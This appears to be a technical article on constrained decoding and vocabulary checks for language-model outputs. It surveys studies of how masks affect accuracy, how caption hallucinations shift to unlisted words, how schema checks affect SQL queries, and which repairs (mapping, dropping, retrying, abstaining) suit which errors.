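The proof is sound, but it guarantees little. In the example, the mask raises the right item's probability by less than one percentage point and the wrong item's by 83. Without the mask, 79% of the answers would be a word outside the list, which any program could catch, whereas with the mask 84% are wrong answers that are on the list and pass the check.

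The proof also requires that the mask allow the right answer and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer be the same with and without the mask. Most experiments on how much constrained decoding hurts performance do not meet the second condition.

### What experiments show about accuracy

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared free and constrained answers from 11 open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, and six had further training to follow instructions or chat. One task was SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about a passage. The table shows how often the answer contained the right phrase.

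| Model | Base, free | Base, constrained | Instruction-tuned, free | Instruction-tuned, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

Schall and de Melo conclude that constraints often help base models and frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on tasks where the model writes its own answer. On SQuAD, all six instruction-tuned models got worse, by 2 to 11 percentage points, but so did three of the five base models, by 17 to 34 points. The other two base models improved, but the average loss was still larger for base models (10 points) than for instruction-tuned ones (8 points).

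The scoring favours unconstrained answers because they could run to 64 tokens, and a longer answer is more likely to contain the right phrase. When the models wrote short biographies, scored by the share of statements that were true, five of the six instruction-tuned models did better with constraints.

Choosing a label from a fixed set is closer to a multiple-choice test. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, nine of the 11 models scored within about four points of their unconstrained score, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B fell from 54.4% to 41.0% and Phi-3 from 67.4% to 55.4%. In both conditions the researchers compared the probabilities of the given options without using a mask. The "constrained" condition only placed the opening of a JSON object before the options. The results therefore do not show what happens when a model would have written something outside the options.

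The SQuAD experiment also changed both the mask and the prompt, since Schall and de Melo picked the best prompt separately for free and constrained answers. When they combined the mask with a prompt written for free text, Mistral 7B's base version dropped from 71.5% to 4.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of masking while keeping the prompt and the reasoning the same. Models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters worked out the last letters of four names, and a 32-billion-parameter model then extracted the answer from their reasoning, with or without a mask that allowed exactly four letters. The mask raised accuracy for all six models tested this way, by 3 to 6 points with plain-text answers and by 1 to 3 points with JSON. This supports their view that earlier studies mostly measured the effect of asking for a different format. But the result provides little evidence about how masking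 affects small models, because only the large model was masked.

#### Small models

Two other studies from 2026 applied masks to small models directly and reached opposite results.

| Model | Parameters | Study | Change in accuracy with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | Ray | −11.9 points |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | Chavan | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Chavan | +21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | Ray | −20.0 |
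| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | Ray | about +6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | Ray | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Chavan | +21.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | Chavan | +7.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | Chavan | 0 |

(The figure for SmolLM2 follows from Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, who gives the average for three models and the losses of the other two.)

Model size does not explain why the mask helped in one study and hurt in the other, but the tasks may. Chavan used 14 tasks such as reading a receipt, where a typical error was to write the price as text ("4.98") instead of a number. The model had the right value, and the mask corrected its form. Ray used small puzzles, including two-step arithmetic. Without the mask, the models solved 32% of the arithmetic problems, but only 33% of their outputs were valid JSON, so many outputs probably included written-out working. With the mask, the schema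 allowed only the answer, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Across all of Ray's puzzles, valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100% with the mask, and right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the right answers given without the mask were in a form that a program could not use, so the share of answers that were both right and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that were wrong but passed validation rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

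Ray's most surprising result is that Qwen2.5 1.5B's share of correct entries on 200 requests to schedule a meeting fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it, although all its output was valid in both cases. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the duration, as when the model booked 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. According to the proof, this drop should not happen if the prompt is the same and the mask permits the correct entry. The prompts may have differed, or the mask may have fixed the order or spacing of the fields more strictly than the validator did. SmolLM2's results also varied between two programs that apply masks, so developers should test the exact combination of model, schema and software.

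Several researchers suggest letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single pass, while *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that writes a free draft first and then converts it. This approach suits closed vocabularies, where only the label needs a mask.

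Blocking outside items can't supply content that the model lacks. One of Chavan's tasks required a web search and an email, but the schema accepted any list with at least one action, and Qwen3 0.6B only searched. Llama 3.2 1B did both and got full marks, even though its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Errors that move to unlisted words

Blocking items can also shift errors to places the evaluation does not cover. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) found this in image captions, where a hallucination is an object that is not in the picture. The model may use any word, so "vocabulary" here means only the list of words the system checks.

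Whenever a caption names a new object, CLOSE prompts the model separately to check whether that object is in the image. It combines the answer with a score from the model's internal states and refuses the riskiest mentions. For each refused mention, it deletes the word, bans its spellings and lets the model continue. Wang and Lai ran it on 500 images with Qwen3-VL-8B, at a setting meant to refuse 35% of mentions. They checked mentions of words from either the official vocabulary of AMBER, a captioning benchmark, or a much wider list of 21,451 nouns.

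| Words checked | Hallucinations in official vocabulary | Hallucinations outside it | All hallucinations | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 159 | 153 | 312 | 5,750 |
| Official vocabulary | 0 | 210 | 210 | 4,940 |
| Wider list | 2 | 7 | 9 | 4,346 |

The first check removed a third of the hallucinations, but a metric that counts only official words would show that it removed all of them. Hallucinations outside the official vocabulary rose by 57 (95% interval 29 to 85), and some of these were the refused objects under other names. Misspellings and words in other languages also got past the bans. One model wrote "bowel" after the system refused "bowl", and Qwen3-VL-8B wrote refused objects in Chinese in 83 of 1,004 captions until Wang and Lai banned non-English letters.

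The wider list cut the total to 9, but the captions named 24% fewer real objects. The official list alone had already cost 14%. A milder setting costs less: on 100 other images, refusing 20% of mentions with the wider list reduced hallucinations from 85 to 18 and real objects by 10%. (Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the objects without knowing which system wrote the caption. Both runs used the same model, so they may share some errors.)

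Masking one slot of a triple can likewise shift an error into another slot. If the mask covers only the relation, a model could move the blocked phrase into the object and write (Net cash, has_value, driven by investing activities). This triple passes both tests, because the relation is on the list and the object is in the sentence, but it gives no value. An evaluation of a mask therefore has to check the other slots too, for example by comparing whole triples with reference answers.

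### Checking database queries against the schema

Instead of blocking tokens, a program can check the finished output. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* describes a system that does this for database queries. It reads the current tables and columns from the database, puts the relevant ones in the prompt and then calculates a hallucination index for the query:

hallucination index = distinct column references that do not exist in their table / all distinct column references

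The index is the share of distinct items in a query that fall outside the allowed vocabulary, so a query with five distinct references, one of them to a missing column, scores 0.2. A real column counts as zero whether or not it is the right one for the question.

The test used 500 questions, GPT-4o-mini and a database with eight main tables.

| What the model received | Queries that ran | Right result | Wrong result |
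|---|---|---|---|
| No schema | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Schema in a hand-written prompt | 475 | 310 | 165 |
| Schema selected by SAL, with checks | 487 | 313 | 174 |

Showing the model the schema cut the share of queries that failed to run from 97.6% to 5% or less, and SAL and the hand-written prompt were almost equally accurate. SAL's advantage is that nobody has to write the prompt, though its developers tailored its keyword lists to this database.

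Correct results rose from 11 to 313, while queries that ran but returned a wrong result rose from 1 to 174. This is an improvement overall, but the remaining errors are worse because users notice when a query crashes but can't tell that a total is wrong just by looking at it.

### Mapping, dropping, asking again and abstaining

No published study seems to test the main repairs on copied and invented items separately. The evidence for each repair comes from different tasks, but it suggests which repair suits which type of item.

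**Mapping** replaces an outside item with an allowed one and works best for near variants. SAL rewrites O.ORDERDATE as O.O_ORDERDATE when only the prefix is missing. Such rewrites produced 22 of its 313 correct results without another model call. Copied items are riskier to map because some, like driven_by, have no allowed equivalent. In the object-detection study, labels that named something else seldom located the right object. A mapping program therefore needs to be able to return no match, as in *LEC-KG*.

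A mask also maps items, but it leaves no record, so nobody could find and correct a Killed_By that became Kill.

Dropping works better for invented items than for copied ones, because the text has no phrase to guide a replacement for an invented item. When the check is exact, such as whether a code is in the official release, dropping an item that fails can't lose a correct code. It does lose the diagnosis the code stood for, so the program should keep the medical term and look up candidate codes for it. This approach almost eliminated non-existent codes in the SNOMED CT study. When the check is only an estimate, as in CLOSE, dropping also removes true items.

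**Asking again** works when the message identifies the error. SAL lists the invalid columns and the valid ones for the same table, which recovered another 15 queries. Retries with a message that the query had run but returned the wrong result fixed none of the 174. In the robot planning tests, naming the absent objects similarly worked better than a general warning. Asking again can help with both copied and invented items, but only if an allowed answer exists. Otherwise, the model may just choose a wrong label from the list.

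**Abstaining** means giving an allowed answer such as "none of these", which is the right response when the vocabulary lacks the needed element. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* cites a benchmark in which systems limited to defined business terms typically failed by refusing, while models that wrote queries directly gave confident wrong numbers. It also cites a test in which checking queries against an ontology brought accuracy to about 72% and the error rate to 19%, with the rest presumably unanswered. Cube, which published the paper, has a commercial interest in such systems, but the cited results come from others.

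However, offering a "none of these" option is not enough. Models that could write a placeholder for an uncertain medical code still invented codes about as often, and robots given impossible tasks often attempted them anyway. A mask does not help either, because it only rescales the probabilities of the allowed items. If "none of these" had a 2% chance in the basket example, the mask would raise it to 2.1%.

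### Why to log the split before repair

The hypothetical models A and B from earlier each have 20 outside items among 200. A copied 16 and invented 4, while B copied 4 and invented 16. Suppose that mapping to the nearest allowed label gives the right answer for 75% of copied items and 25% of invented ones.

| Model | Right after mapping all 20 | Wrong after mapping all 20 | Wrong if the program maps only copied items and drops the rest |
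|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 13 | 1 |

Both models have an outside rate of 10% before the repair and 0% after it, but mapping puts almost twice as many errors into B's database as into A's. Dropping the invented items would prevent 12 of B's 13 errors but lose 4 right answers. For A, it would prevent 3 errors and lose 1 right answer. A developer can make this comparison only if the log includes each original item, its class, the repair and the final item.

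Constrained decoding never produces the outside item, so there is nothing to classify afterwards. One solution is to run a sample of the same prompts without the mask. Another is to record how much probability the mask blocks at each step, along with the most likely blocked token. In the basket example, the mask blocks 99% of the probability after "bas", and the blocked token "ket" completes "basket", which a program can find in the instruction.
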